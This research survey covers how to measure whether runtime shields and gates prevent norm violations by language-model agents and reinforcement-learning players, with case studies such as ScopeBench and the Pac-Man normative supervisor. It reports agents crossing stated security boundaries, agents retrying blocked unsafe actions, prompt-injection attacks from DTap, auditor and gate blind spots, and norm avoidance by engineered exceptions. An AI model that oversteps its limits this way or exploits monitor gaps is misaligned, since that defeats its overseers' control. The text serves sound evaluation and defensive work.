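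Runs of language-model agents with and without enforcement are hard to match. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate with rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Five models handled 278 customer-service tasks from the benchmark $\tau^2$-bench, once without the gate, once with a gate that only refused, and once with a gate that also named the broken rule. The models sampled their words at random, so two runs of a task could diverge before the gate blocked anything. The largest model solved 71.2 percent of tasks with explained refusals and 75.9 percent with bare ones. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare refusals, it had received no refusal in the run with explained refusals, so the explanations cannot have caused those failures.

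Sankar and colleagues used a second benchmark, DTap, which attacks agents with malicious instructions. They turned off random sampling and started both runs in each pair from the same saved state, but only 82.8 percent of the pairs matched exactly up to the first call that the gate would stop.

A control run can measure this background variation. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, restores the state before a chosen action, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue. The control restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action, with fresh random samples afterwards. The difference in outcomes estimates the effect of the substitution, apart from the effect of rerunning the agent. *TRACER* (2026), which studies how much tool output an agent should keep in memory, reduces the noise further by giving both continuations the same three seeds.

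An experimenter could apply either technique to a blocked call by comparing what happens if the block stands with what happens if the call goes through. The saved state has to be exact, however. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that replay reconstructs only the steps before the intervention, and does so reliably only if the system responds deterministically and the experimenter resets or isolates anything outside it. If the agent sends real emails, for example, each run changes the conditions in which the next one starts.

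### Logging without acting, and replaying old traces

A log-only shield records the actions it would have blocked but lets the policy take them. One run then gives the violation rate before enforcement, the share of violations the shield detects, and the harmless actions it would have stopped. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *AgentPolicyForge* while collecting training data for a gate. They executed valid tool calls in a sandbox, even if the gate would have blocked them, to check what each call did.

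The log matches what would happen under a live shield only up to the first action the shield would have blocked. After that, the logged run continues from a state that a live shield would have prevented. The log also cannot show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, as Ray's pair of identical-looking agents demonstrates.

Recorded traces have the same limit, and they may also lack information that the shield would have had. When Sankar and colleagues applied their rules to the 1,390 episodes run without a gate, they found 33 forbidden calls that had executed and changed something, in 28 episodes. That count is a lower bound because nobody can establish afterwards whether the customer would have consented. They found only 13 calls that lacked authority in this replay, whereas lack of authority was the most common reason for a block in the live runs, accounting for 572 of 1,702 blocked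 calls.

In the live runs, the number of blocks also depended on what the agent did after a refusal. With the same tasks, models and rules, the gate blocked 983 calls when it refused without explanation and 719 when it explained its refusals. One model made 271 blocked calls while trying 141 distinct actions, or 1.9 attempts per action. Traces recorded without a gate contain no such retries.

The three designs should agree closely when the shield rarely blocks the policy's actions. When it blocks them often, only the live comparison measures the total effect, though logs and traces can still show what the shield detects.

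### Rates per step, episode and opportunity

Suppose that episode $i$ of $n$ has $T_i$ steps, $V_i$ violations and $O_i$ opportunities, meaning steps at which a norm applies and the policy could break it. Three rates follow:

$$r_{\text{step}}=\frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sum_i T_i},\qquad r_{\text{episode}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf 1[V_i>0],\qquad r_{\text{opportunity}}=\frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sum_i O_i}.$$

The middle formula counts an episode once, however many violations it contains. The choice of rate can change how a result looks. Shi and colleagues' controllers broke a limit in 7.9 percent of episodes. If each of those episodes contained one violation and all episodes ran to full length, the rate per step was about 0.0016 percent.

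The rate per opportunity comes closest to describing the policy's own tendency, since the other two also depend on how often opportunities arise. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by crossing a stated boundary. In one task, an agent has to look for a confidential code in a helpdesk system without changing who owns a ticket, but it can read the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself. Eight models crossed the boundary in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. Caldwell and colleagues treat these rates as upper limits for tasks that also have a permitted solution. The rates also depend on skill, because a model that cannot find a way across the boundary has little opportunity to cross it. The two weakest models seldom completed even the unrestricted tasks.

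Shields also change the denominators used to calculate violation rates. An agent that gives up after the shield first blocks it takes fewer steps and has fewer opportunities to break the norm, so its violations per episode fall even if it is just as likely to break the norm at the next opportunity. Reporting violations both per episode and per opportunity reveals this effect.

None of these rates accounts for severity. If $V_k$ is the number of violations of class $k$ and $w_k$ is the harm assigned to each, the expected harm per episode is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_kV_k$. Choosing the weights takes judgement, but an experimenter can avoid it by reporting each class separately. A bare count can mislead. In the replay by Sankar and colleagues, 312 calls failed a rule because the agent had used a tool or argument that did not exist for it. None of these calls took effect, so a total that included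 them would mostly count harmless mistakes.

### Interventions, over-blocking and recovery

The intervention rate is the share of steps or episodes in which the shield changes what the policy proposed. Shi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation, and unnecessary if no violation would have happened without it. If $N$ of $I$ interventions are necessary, $N/I$ measures the shield's precision. They tuned their shield's threshold by minimising $\log(V+1)-N/(I+1)$, where $V$ is the number of violations. This penalises violations first and unnecessary interventions second.

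Neither $I$ nor $N$ gives the violation rate before enforcement. One cart-and-pole controller broke a limit in 47 of 1,000 episodes without a shield. On the same task, the new shield intervened 1,133 times and an older one 1,941 times. Shi and colleagues explain that even the number of necessary interventions may differ from the number of violations without a shield, because each correction puts the system on a new path, which may avoid some of the original violations and lead to others that would not have occurred otherwise.

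Over-blocking can also be measured with more than one denominator. If the policy proposes $H$ harmless actions and the shield blocks $F$ of them, the false-block rate is $F/H$, while $F/I$ is the share of all blocks that were unwarranted. For example, if 100 of 10,000 proposals are violations, a shield that blocks all the violations and 1 percent of the harmless proposals has a false-block rate of 1 percent, but about half of its blocks are unwarranted.

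*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies gates for agents that restart jobs, delete files or change access rights while other users alter the same records. One gate refuses an action if the record has changed since the agent read it. It blocked 80 percent of the actions that were still harmless, which amounted to 36 percent of all decisions. Another gate, which checks only the facts that make the action permissible, blocked none of the harmless actions.

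In episodes with many calls, per-call results can hide whether an attack succeeded. Shang and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one violating call executes before any block, because a later block does not undo that call. Their gate can stop a call or only flag it. The underlying model flagged 96.7 percent of violating calls before training and 96.8 percent after. The share of attacks that succeeded still fell from 19.6 to 8.2 percent, because the trained gate stopped more of the calls that the untrained one had only flagged. The share of harmless episodes with at least one block rose from 3.6 to 7.5 percent.

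Recovery after a block can mean that the agent later performs the blocked action legitimately, for instance after asking the customer to confirm. By this measure, agents in the trial by Sankar and colleagues recovered 5.5 percent of denied actions after bare refusals and 9.1 percent after explained ones. It can also mean that the agent completes the whole task after being blocked:

$$\text{recovery rate}=P(\text{success}\mid \text{at least one block}).$$

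Blocks tend to occur in difficult tasks, which the agent might have failed anyway, so a low value does not prove that the blocks caused the failures. The fair comparison is with the agent's success on those same tasks when the shield is off.

### Safe success and unsafe success

A task's success rate can fall because the shield gets in the way or because the agent used to succeed by breaking rules. Let $S_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. With $Z_i=1$ for an episode that contains a violation, and 0 for the rest, success splits into two parts:

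$$\text{safe success}=\frac1n\sum_i S_i(1-Z_i),\qquad \text{unsafe success}=\frac1n\sum_i S_iZ_i.$$

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, use this split for customer-service agents.

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but commits a violation in 15 of those 60. A gate then blocks every violation. The agent finds a permitted route in 5 of the 15 cases and fails in the other 10. Overall success drops from 60 to 50, while safe success rises from 45 to 50. An experimenter who reports only overall success would conclude that the gate made the agent less useful.

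Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, distinguish ordinary task success from whether the effect the user authorised occurred. After a block, the agent may still bring about that effect or fail to, and in either case the benchmark's success score may not match the outcome.

### When the shield's own rules judge the result

Sankar and colleagues found that forbidden calls had effects in 2.0 percent of episodes without a gate and in 0.0 percent with their gate. They note that the second figure holds by construction. The gate lets through only calls that its rules allow, and the same rules determine what counts as a violation. The zero confirms that the software works as designed, but it does not measure violations of norms that the rules omit or misstate. Two other gates scored 1.6 and 2.6 percent, but these scores were based on the rules of Sankar and colleagues'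 gate, which the other two were not built to enforce.

In a second measurement, a language model read the benchmark's original prose policy and judged whether any executed call had broken it. It flagged 9.7 percent of episodes without the gate, 5.6 percent when the gate refused calls without explanation, and 6.5 percent when the gate explained its refusals. Enforcement therefore reduced the share of flagged episodes by about two fifths at most, although it removed every violation as defined by the gate's own rules.

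The true figure probably lies between the two. Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 episodes that the judge had flagged under explained refusals. Some involved requirements that the Lean rules did not cover, and in others the simulated customer's confirmation had been recorded wrongly. Others were errors by the judge. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming although the gate had evidence that the line was abroad. The judge was also one of the five models under test, so it graded some of its own episodes.

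Zheng and colleagues separated the two roles more clearly. Their auditor is a program with its own table of requirements, and it examines what changed in the database. For conditions covered by the gate's rules, the auditor's results matched those rules in every trial, and it found no unsafe change in 3,520 decisions. The researchers then added five hazards outside the rules, such as deleting a file just after another job had started to depend on it. The gate that checks only the declared facts let all five through in every trial, and the auditor flagged all five. The perfect agreement on covered conditions had not revealed this weakness. The auditor is only partly independent, because the same team wrote both it and the gate for the same set of tasks.

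An auditor should take the norms from their original source, inspect outcomes, and not know whether the shield was on. It should also apply the same standard to shielded and unshielded runs, because auditing one set more broadly than the other would misstate the shield's effect.

### Errors in the auditor

In ScopeBench, the secret code lies behind the boundary, so an agent that submits it must have crossed it. An automatic check for submitted codes found 227 violations in 1,440 restricted runs. A language-model judge then read the remaining 1,213 runs and flagged 331 more. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the code but not submitted it. In the other 285, it had crossed the boundary without finding the code, or had at least sent a forbidden request.

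Some of those requests failed. A request to a forbidden computer breaks a ban on contacting it even if the computer returns an error, but a failed attempt to reassign a ticket leaves the ticket unchanged. ScopeBench counts both as violations, and its total would be lower under a definition that requires the forbidden effect to occur.

The judge also flagged too many runs. A human expert reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 cleared runs without knowing the judge's verdicts, and confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the cleared ones. If the same share of all 331 flags is genuine, the judge found about 238 real violations, and the total falls from 558 to about 465. Human judgement is also imperfect. In an earlier set of 100 runs, five annotators were unanimous on only 68, and most of the judge's false alarms were among the other 32.

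Caldwell and colleagues correct for such errors with a standard formula. Let $r$ be the true share of runs with a violation. The auditor's sensitivity $Se$ is the share of violating runs that it flags, and its specificity $Sp$ is the share of compliant runs that it clears. It will flag a share

$$q=Se\cdot r+(1-Sp)(1-r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

For the 1,213 runs, $q=0.273$, $Se=1$ and $Sp=0.905$, which gives $r=0.197$, or again about 238 violations.

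The formula also shows how false alarms distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a shield reduces the true rate from 10 percent to zero, and the auditor catches every violation but wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant runs. The auditor will report 14.5 percent before and 5 percent after, so the shield will appear to have removed about two thirds of violations when it removed all of them. The correction works only if the auditor's error rates are the same with and without the shield, and they may not be. In the trial by Sankar and colleagues, for example, the faulty confirmation records could arise only in runs with the gate.

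An auditor can also err by making little use of the rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested systems that judge whether a described case breaks a written regulation. Their own detector, which reads a model's internal activity, ranked a violating case above a compliant one 95 percent of the time. It did equally well when they deleted the regulation from the text, so it had apparently learnt what violations tend to sound like.

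One commercial-style gate model, Latent Policy Guard, receives the rule and correctly cited the relevant clause's position in 91 to 95 percent of cases. When the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the model's verdict changed in only 7.1 percent of cases. Its developers had earlier reported a similar weakness in two other guards, which switched their verdicts to "safe" in 64 and 36 percent of cases after the violated rule was removed.

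Sadhu and colleagues then built a test in which neither the rule nor the case alone reveals the answer. Each of 200 sets combines two rules with two cases, and reversing the rule reverses the verdict. Existing detectors that answer in a single pass performed at or near chance. A language model limited to one-word answers got none of the sets entirely right, but it got 74 percent right when it could reason step by step. That result comes from 40 sets and a single prompt, so it is better evidence that the test is solvable than of which auditor to use.

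An auditor with this weakness will flag permitted conduct that sounds suspicious and pass forbidden conduct that sounds routine. If the gate relies on a similar model, both may miss the same violations. Experimenters can test for this before an audit by giving the auditor some traces twice, once with the real rule and once with its opposite, and checking that the verdicts flip.

### What zero observed violations supports

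Suppose an experimenter runs $n$ independent episodes with the shield on and sees no violation. If the true rate per episode is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\ \text{for large } n.$$

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
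|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Shi and colleagues report no violations in 1,000 shielded episodes for each system, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.3 percent. The quadcopter broke a limit in 18.2 percent of episodes without a shield, so this result is strong evidence of a large reduction. For the line of four cars, the rate without a shield was only 0.7 percent, so the same result establishes a much smaller relative improvement. After only 20 episodes without a violation, an experimenter could not rule out a violation rate of one in eight.

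The bound also applies to auditors. The expert who reviewed ScopeBench found no missed violations in 50 cleared runs, so up to 5.8 percent of all cleared runs could still contain one, or about 51 of the 882.

The episodes must be independent and resemble those in which the shield will operate. The 3,520 clean decisions in the database experiment come from 16 operations under 11 conditions, each repeated 20 times. If a scripted case gives the same result every time, the repetitions add almost no information, and the experiment effectively has 176 distinct cases. Zheng and colleagues therefore report such zeros as plain counts. In their live trial, Ahad and colleagues similarly treat each of the 14 tasks as one unit, however many times they ran it.

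If a theorem rules out violations of a covered norm, a thousand episodes without violations test the theorem's premises. The bound calculated from those episodes then describes how often the premises could fail under the test conditions.

### Why the policy with fewer violations can end up with more

In an invented example, two policies run for 100 episodes each. Policy A commits 40 violations of covered norms and 1 of an uncovered norm. Policy B commits 5 violations of covered norms and 4 of uncovered norms.

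| Violations per 100 episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Before enforcement: covered norms | 40 | 5 |
| Before enforcement: uncovered norms | 1 | 4 |
| Before enforcement: total | 41 | 9 |
| With a perfect shield on covered norms | 1 | 4 |
| With the same shield, if a tenth of blocks cause a new violation | 5 | 4.5 |

Without a shield, A commits more than four times as many violations as B. A perfect shield on the covered norms reverses the order, because it removes nearly all of A's violations and only about half of B's. Displacement, in which a block leads to a new violation, can reverse it again. If this happens for one block in ten, A's 40 blocks add 4 violations and B's 5 blocks add 0.5, so A again has more. The two policies tie when $3/35$ of blocks, or 8.6 percent, cause a new violation. If both agents retried as often as the model that had 1.9 blocked calls per action,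 and each block carried the same risk, they would tie at 4.5 percent.

The general sum follows from asking how each residual violation got past the shield. Some violations happen only because of an earlier block. Call their number $D$, for displaced. Every remaining violation breaks either an uncovered norm ($U$) or a covered one. If the norm is covered, either the shield failed to recognise the violation ($M$, for missed) or it recognised the danger but had no compliant action to substitute ($N_{\text{un}}$, for unavoidable). These cases exhaust the possibilities, so the residual total is

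$$R=M+U+N_{\text{un}}+D.$$

To connect this with violations before enforcement, let $C$ be the number of covered violations that the policy attempts. The shield misses a share $\beta$ of them and cannot avoid a share $\nu$. It also blocks $F$ harmless actions. If each block causes $\delta$ new violations on average,

$$R=U+(\beta+\nu)C+\delta\big[(1-\beta-\nu)C+F\big].$$

Setting $\beta$, $\nu$ and $F$ to zero gives the invented example. The equation also shows that over-blocking can create violations, since an agent that loses a permitted route may take a forbidden one. With a good shield, the coefficient of $C$ is small, so even a large difference in covered violations before enforcement has little effect on the count afterwards, while uncovered violations carry over in full.

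The equation is an approximation when $C$ and $U$ come from runs without the shield. An agent that stops working after a block commits fewer violations of both kinds, while one that keeps trying attempts more covered violations. Each retry also gives an imperfect gate another chance to make an error. Zheng and colleagues found that agents proposed the same unsafe action again after 48.2 percent of blocks when the gate's message included only a notice that a record had changed and a possibly outdated copy of it. The rate was 1.6 percent when the message included the failed condition and the current value.

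Each term needs different evidence. A second auditor can find missed violations of the covered norms, and an auditor with a wider set of norms can find violations of uncovered norms. In the DTap trial, for instance, 289 attacks succeeded although the gate admitted no call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls does not cover. The shield can log the unavoidable cases by recording each step at which it found no acceptable action.

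Displacement takes the most work to measure, because someone has to restore the state before each block and count later violations with and without the block. Small samples are of limited use here too. If 20 replayed blocks produce no new violation, the share of blocks that cause one could still be as high as 14 percent, well above the 8.6 percent at which the ranking of policies A and B reverses.

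## Experiments in games: enforcing norms on a trained player

Computer games make it easy to run the same policy thousands of times with and without a shield. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) did this with Pac-Man in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. They set a rule against eating ghosts and counted how many ghosts several players still ate.

Pac-Man moves through a maze, earning 10 points for each of 97 food pellets and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step. Two ghosts wander at random, and touching one ends the game and deducts 500 points. Eating one of the two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. Eating ghosts, which breaks the norm, can therefore bring in 800 of the 2,170 points available.

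### From a norm to a list of permitted moves

The shield, which Neufeld and colleagues call a normative supervisor, masks the actions that the norms forbid. At each step it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and which of the five actions (north, south, east, west and stop) are available. A theorem prover works out which of the available actions are forbidden, and the policy takes the action it rates highest among the rest.

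The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, which has three types of rules. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless a conflicting rule overrides it, and a priority order determines which rule takes precedence. A defeater only blocks another rule's conclusion, so it can express a permission.

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5). The prover reaches its verdict on moving north in four steps:

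1. The facts give both positions and state that the ghost is scared.
2. A definitional rule says that a ghost within one step of the cell north of Pac-Man counts as "in range to the north". That cell is (2,4), so this ghost counts.
3. The norm supplies the duty not to eat ghosts, $O(\neg\text{eat})$.
4. A last rule turns this duty into a ban on the move:

$$\text{scared},\ \text{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\text{eat})\ \Rightarrow_O\ \neg\text{North}.$$

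The supervisor blocks the move north even though the ghost may wander off and leave the move harmless, because Neufeld and colleagues count any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation. They did not measure how often this blocks harmless moves. The program rewrites the range rules for the current positions, which usually keeps the theory below 50 rules. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

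Sometimes the norms forbid every available action. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". It adds a made-up duty to perform each action in turn, and reads from the prover's log which rules then apply and which ones lose. The action with the highest score wins, and the policy breaks ties:

$$\text{score}=\#\text{applied}-\#\text{defeated}.$$

This score treats all rules as equally serious. It also depends on how the rules are written, since stating the same ban twice would double its weight. Neufeld (2024) later argued in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that the supervisor's notion of a violation was too narrow to detect every breach, and proposed counting violations directly.

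### Three players with and without the supervisor

Neufeld and colleagues trained two players on 250 games each and tested them on 1,000. The "hungry" player's training distinguished scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learned to hunt the scared ones for points. The "safe" player's training did not, so it learned to avoid all ghosts. A third player moved at random.

| Player | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
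|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Off | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | On | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Safe | Off | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | On | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Random | Off | 0% | −445 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Random | On | 0% | −449 | 0 | 0.003 |

Without the supervisor, the hungry player ate 1.74 ghosts per game and the safe player 0.067, a 26-fold difference. With the supervisor, they ate 0.043 and 0.020, about a twofold difference. The supervisor cut the hungry player's violations by 97.5 percent but the safe player's by only 70 percent.

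The violation rates before enforcement therefore predicted which player would commit more violations with the supervisor on, but not by how much. If 30 percent of the hungry player's violations had remained, as they did for the safe player, it would have eaten about 0.52 ghosts per game, twelve times the actual figure.

This is likely because the two players ate ghosts for different reasons. The hungry player mostly chased them, which the supervisor can stop by removing the move that would eat the ghost. The safe player never learned to seek ghosts, so a larger share of its violations probably happened when it had no way out. The share of violations that a shield cannot prevent thus depends on the policy as well as the shield.

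The remaining difference between the two players, 43 ghosts against 20, is probably real. If each ghost eaten was an independent event, the 95 percent range for the ratio is about 1.3 to 3.6. This range accounts for luck in the test games but not in training, because the table describes only one trained player of each type. Oddly, the safe player's baseline shows it eating almost nine times as many orange ghosts as blue ones. Nothing in the description of its training separates the colours, and Neufeld and colleagues do not explain the imbalance.

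The random player had the fewest violations both before and after enforcement because it had few opportunities to eat a scared ghost. Its average score shows that it usually died early, so it rarely reached a power pellet. Violations per step spent near scared ghosts would be a fairer comparison.

The hungry player won almost as often under enforcement, but its average score fell by 398 points. It lost about 339 of these because it no longer ate ghosts. Longer games may explain most of the rest, since the player loses a point per step.

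### Where the remaining violations came from

The supervisor records each time it finds no compliant action. In all but one of these cases across 2,000 games, Pac-Man stood in a corridor or a corner with two ways out and a scared ghost near each. Standing still did not help, because a ghost could walk into him. In the remaining case, he was in a dead end and a ghost blocked the only exit. Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only two situations in which the vegan norm leaves no compliant action.

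The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it does nothing to keep Pac-Man out of such traps. By contrast, the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues compute exclude any state from which the environment can force a violation. The hungry player probably gets trapped more often because it heads towards ghosts until the supervisor blocks the last step. The underlying problem, which Neufeld (2024) identifies, is that a supervisor separate from the policy cannot make the norms part of the policy's planning, so the policy never learns to avoid states where compliance will be impossible.

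Whoever writes the rules can add the missing foresight by hand. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues also forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets. The ghosts then never became scared, so he ate none, but the hungry player won only 13.9 percent of its games. In some losses, ghosts cornered him in places where he could have escaped if the cells had not been forbidden. In others, the policy rated the forbidden direction highest and stopping second, so Pac-Man waited beside the pellet until a ghost caught him. When the researchers forbade whole regions around the power pellets, he could no longer reach all the food and lost every game.

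These bans forbid much more than the norm requires. A shield that estimates risk over several steps might allow a power pellet when both ghosts are far away, which would probably preserve more wins. Nobody has compared the two approaches in this maze.

Pac-Man broke a milder norm for a different reason. Under the "vegetarian" norm, he may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. In a preliminary test of 100 games, he ate one blue ghost even though a compliant move was available and the supervisor had approved the move he made. He and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game marks ghosts as scared before it determines who eats whom, but the supervisor's rules covered only ghosts that were already scared.

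Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against approaching such spots when a ghost is near, and the next 100 games had no violation. This is weak evidence that the norm worked, because a violation that occurred once in 100 games can easily be absent from the next 100. In the full test of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts even without the extra norm. The researchers credit the longer training, which may have kept him out of the relevant parts of the maze. The extra norm did not visibly reduce his win rate, which was 90.1 percent with it and 89.3 percent without it.

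### Exceptions, and duties that follow a violation

Two other norm bases tested permissions. Under "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one he may eat any others. Under "switch", after eating one ghost he may eat only others of the same colour.

| Norm base | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 43 | 43 | 90.7% |
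| All-or-nothing | 55 | 97 | 91.4% |
| Switch | 57 | 68 | 90.6% |

All-or-nothing more than doubled the number of ghosts eaten, but violations rose much less because the exception permitted eating the later ghosts. Experimenters who change the norms should therefore report the player's behavior as well as its violations.

Neufeld and colleagues think violations rose because the player earned more reward after each first offence and learned to enter situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. Chance is also an adequate explanation, since the difference between 55 and 43 is well within ordinary variation. Their explanation also requires that the player was still learning while the supervisor was on. This doesn't fit well with the original description in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021), which places the supervisor in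 the control loop of an already trained agent. If learning did continue, these tests don't isolate the effect of adding a shield after training.

The last norm base contains a contrary-to-duty obligation, which requires Pac-Man to be standing still if he does eat a ghost. Eating the ghost still counts as a violation, which it would not under an exception. Neufeld and colleagues applied this norm base to one recorded trap, with a ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. Moving east, moving west and stopping all broke the vegan norm. Moving east or west also broke the new obligation, so the supervisor recommended only stopping. The example shows that the logic gives the intended answer, but the researchers report no violation rates for this norm base.

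### Answer sets and weak constraints

In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for all sets of statements that fit a list of rules. They wrote the norms as weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty, each with a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of constraints broken at the highest level, then moves to the next level down. When every action breaks some norm, this ranks the actions by the importance of the norms they break, whereas the original supervisor's score only counts rules.

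For the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 0.031 ghosts per game with the new supervisor, compared with 0.043 with the original. With 1,000 games each, that difference could be due to chance. The average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. Hatschka and colleagues also report fewer forbidden ghosts eaten under the vegetarian norm, but they compared their 1,000 games with the preliminary run of 100. When 1,000 games are compared for each supervisor, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost with the new supervisor and none with the original.

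Their "weak vegan" norm base makes better use of the priority levels. Its top priority is never eating the blue ghost. Its lower-priority norms ban eating the orange ghost, unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, and require him to stop for one move after eating. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts, down from 13 under the plain vegan norm, and 43 orange ghosts, up from 18. Some of the orange ghosts were allowed under the exception. When trapped between two scared ghosts of different colours, Pac-Man should now eat the orange one, so a shield can change the kind of violation that occurs even when it cannot prevent one.

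In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) have since used a supervisor based on a deontic form of answer set programming to explain an agent's behaviour. The supervisor can mask actions, punish violations during learning, or both.

### Emergency plans compared with training by punishment

Planning several moves ahead can help an agent avoid traps. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) does this with a method called policy fixing. When the trained policy is about to break a norm, an answer-set planner produces an emergency plan that avoids violations within a chosen horizon or, if that is impossible, minimises the penalty for them. The agent can therefore keep operating when someone adds a norm after training. The planner needs an abstract model of the environment. A deep-learning successor, OFTEN-DEEPRL (Lopez-Miguel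 et al., 2025), integrates the fixes into a neural-network policy.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler compared both methods with one that uses no shield. They defined what counts as a violation of each norm and subtracted points during training whenever one occurred. They trained players with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, in a smaller maze with 55 pellets. The figures for the planning methods come from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues.

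| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: games won | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms, DQN | 3.71 | 84% | 1.85 | 84% |
| No norms, PPO | 3.64 | 85% | 1.82 | 85% |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88% | 0.05 | 74% |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 0.03 | 88% |
| Punishment, DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 0.053 | 90% |
| Punishment, PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 0.024 | 88% |

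Punishment left far fewer violations than either planning method on the vegan norm, while the methods were close on the vegetarian norm. This fits the trap explanation, because a player that loses points for every ghost it eats can learn to stay out of corridors where it would have to eat one. However, the comparison is not a clean test of that explanation, because the punished players had a larger training budget and the two rows without norms describe different players from those that received the policy fixes. The policy fixes' 0.19 also cannot be compared with the original supervisor's 0.043, since ghosts are harder to avoid in the smaller maze.

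The 2026 experiments also measured how often players violated a contrary-to-duty obligation, which the 2022 supervisor study did not. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler gave one set of players three norms: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, do not eat ghosts, and stop for a turn after eating one. The first two conflict once the score reaches 100, so a player that gets that far must break at least one of them. The PPO players ate 1.10 ghosts per game and failed to stop afterwards only 0.003 times per game, compared with about 3.4 times for players trained without norms. These averages cover 20 separately trained players with 10,000 games each, so they are much more reliable than results from a single player.

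Training by punishment also has drawbacks. Each policy that needed 20 million steps took about five hours to train on one processor core. With only the two conflicting norms, the DQN players won just 18 percent of their games. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) notes that the original form of this method requires retraining whenever the norms change. With a supervisor, a norm can be changed by editing a rule. The original form of the method also doesn't guarantee that the best-scoring policy will minimise violations.

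### Shields switched on during training

Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 toolkit adds slippery tiles and moving opponents to a popular set of grid environments, and automatically translates each grid into the model the shield needs. They compared policies trained with and without a shield in two of these small grids, averaging five training runs per condition.

In the first grid, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava, and it could slip north or south with probability 0.1. Shields with risk limits of 1 percent and 0.1 percent kept the agent away from the lava. Both shielded learners earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

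In the second grid, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal, and the shield allowed only actions that carried no risk even if the opponent made the worst possible moves. The shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never found an effective way to avoid the opponent, and the number of catches kept rising.

All of these results come from training. The shielded and unshielded learners learned different policies from different experiences, so the gap between their violation counts reflects both the shield's blocking and its influence on learning. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to freeze each trained policy and test it with the shield on and off. The results do show that, in the lava grid, the task reward alone did not make the learner safe.

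### Norm avoidance

A policy may also satisfy a norm in a way that defeats its purpose. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose worldwide, partly because people with dogs were allowed outside to walk them. Alcaraz uses this example to introduce norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about an exception so that a norm no longer applies. Someone who already owned a dog, or wanted one anyway, used the same exception legitimately.

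Alcaraz's definition therefore depends on how the exception arose. Acting against a norm that an exception has switched off is innocent in two situations:

- Something outside the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no compliant route to its goal.
- The agent caused the exception while pursuing another goal by compliant means, and had no compliant route to that goal that would have left the norm in force.

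In all other cases, the act is norm avoidance. Under the thesis's formal wording, an act is avoidance if either excuse is missing, but in its worked cases, one excuse is enough to rule avoidance out.

The learner keeps separate estimates of future reward, future conduct contrary to a norm, and the chance that an exception will switch the norm off. The agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. The learner can then prioritize avoiding violations and exceptions it is responsible for, and use reward only to choose among the remaining actions.

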